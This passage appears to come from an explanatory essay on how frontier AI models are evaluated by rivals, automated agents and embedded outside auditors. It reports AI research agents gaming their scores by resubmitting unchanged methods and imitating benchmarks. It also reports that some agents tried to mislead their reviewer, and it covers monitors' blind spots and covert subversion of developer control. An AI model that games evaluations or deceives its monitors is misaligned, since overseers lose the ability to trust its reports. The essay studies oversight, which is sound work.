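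Companies can still learn something by testing each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes an August 2025 exchange in which each company ran its own tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mostly in response to attempted misuse, but rated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude models did less well against some attempts to get round their safety training. A rival has no motive to be lenient, and its staff test different scenarios, even if its models share some of the same errors.

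### AI researchers that repair other models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents correct faults as well as look for them. The study covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks.

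The scoring discouraged narrow fixes. It measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed on each benchmark, so raising a model from 60 to 80 per cent counted as one half. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They kept one further safety benchmark hidden, and the leading method improved on the untrained model's score on that benchmark for all ten faults.

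For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven faults these people worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not present this as a fair contest, because each person submitted one idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

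Opus 4.8 both did the work and checked it. One instance read each method's code before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. After the runs, a monitor searched all 1,601 records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight were attempts to mislead the reviewer. One agent planned to use a forbidden kind of data and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

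Opus 4.8 caught these 39 cases, but the true number could be higher, because an excuse that convinces one copy of the model may well convince another. None of the confirmed cases became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, against 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore help to align a stronger one, at least on faults people can already measure. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit, so the result is less convincing than success on the hidden benchmark in the main experiment.

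There may be no benchmark for faults that are harder to detect. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could produce a badly misleading safety case even if none of the agents is scheming. Developers train and select these agents for work that human reviewers approve of. Reviewers remove the errors they can see, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones they are least likely to catch. Even if a hundred such studies support the conclusion that the next model is safe, they may all contain the same mistake.

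### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to have limited access. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten working days of access through the interface customers use. METR studied how much the model would speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

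That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

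Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving access like an employee's. OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each one's role.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Six people with company equipment, office space and internal tools |
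| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Safety practices | Similar to an employee's, with details unsettled when Anthropic announced it |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Depends on the assessment |
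| Goodfire | OpenAI | Activity inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Depends on the assessment |

Nobody has set a common standard that a model must meet. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk report against thresholds that Anthropic wrote. So even a favourable report will not be a certificate like those issued for bridges or aircraft.

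State legislators have also taken up outside audits, with SB 315 in Illinois and two bills in California. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let the public report their misconduct. The evaluations in the table are voluntary, and the companies can decline to renew them.

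### What the evaluators may see and publish

The OpenAI programme gives its evaluators less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

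When Mythos 5 reviewed the Opus 5 assessment, it had broader access to Anthropic's internal discussions than any outside evaluator has to those at OpenAI. The developer's own model has this advantage because it cannot take trade secrets to a competitor.

Employees may hesitate to talk to outside evaluators even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them.

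Publication is also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knows control their own conclusions. The company keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

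Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which are better than that. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but thinks it gives them less access than Altman pledged.

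Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the danger.

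His argument is reasonable, but the public cannot follow METR's evidence, so anyone who relies on the report has to trust METR's judgement. Weaver's machine has the same problem, since it is told that a proof exists but cannot read it.

### What an outsider adds

These evaluators run tests, read code and interview people, much as the developer's own safety staff do. None of them reasons in a stronger formal system than the developer does, but they can bring different incentives and may not make the same mistakes.

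Incentives affect how much a favourable report should raise confidence in a model, as they do when an AI vouches for itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's staff call 99 in 100 safe models safe, but also 60 in 100 unsafe ones, because they want to release them. A less skilled outsider calls 95 in 100 safe models safe and 20 in 100 unsafe ones. Someone who first thought a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should be about 62 per cent confident that it is safe after a favourable report from the developer, and about 83 per cent after one from the outsider.

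In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. The threshold leaves room for judgement, and a company preparing to sell its shares has reasons, which METR does not share, to conclude that its models haven't crossed it.

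The advantage disappears if the company picks an outsider who thinks the way it does. If the outsider in the example also called 60 in 100 unsafe models safe, its good report would be slightly weaker evidence of safety than the developer's. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate for money or operations. Yet it is paying for Accenture's work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

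An experiment with pollution auditors suggests how much this could matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to some of the plants, pay them from a central fund and have other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants responded by polluting less.

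AI companies now choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them, much as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. Paying evaluators from a central fund and assigning them at random would be harder to arrange for AI, because few groups have the skills and the companies worry about their secrets reaching competitors. It would be easier to have a second team regrade a random sample of transcripts without seeing the first team's scores. This would also show how often both teams miss the same faults.

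Independence does not help an auditor who cannot understand the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to generalize from test results to other settings. An evaluator who uses the developer's models to read the transcripts also reintroduces the errors that an outsider was supposed to avoid.

As with proofs, the gap in ability matters less where checking is easier than doing, such as in confirming that logs are complete or that a sandbox blocks outgoing traffic. No comparable check exists for whether a model means what it writes, so an honest auditor who cannot see a fault there will report that there isn't one.
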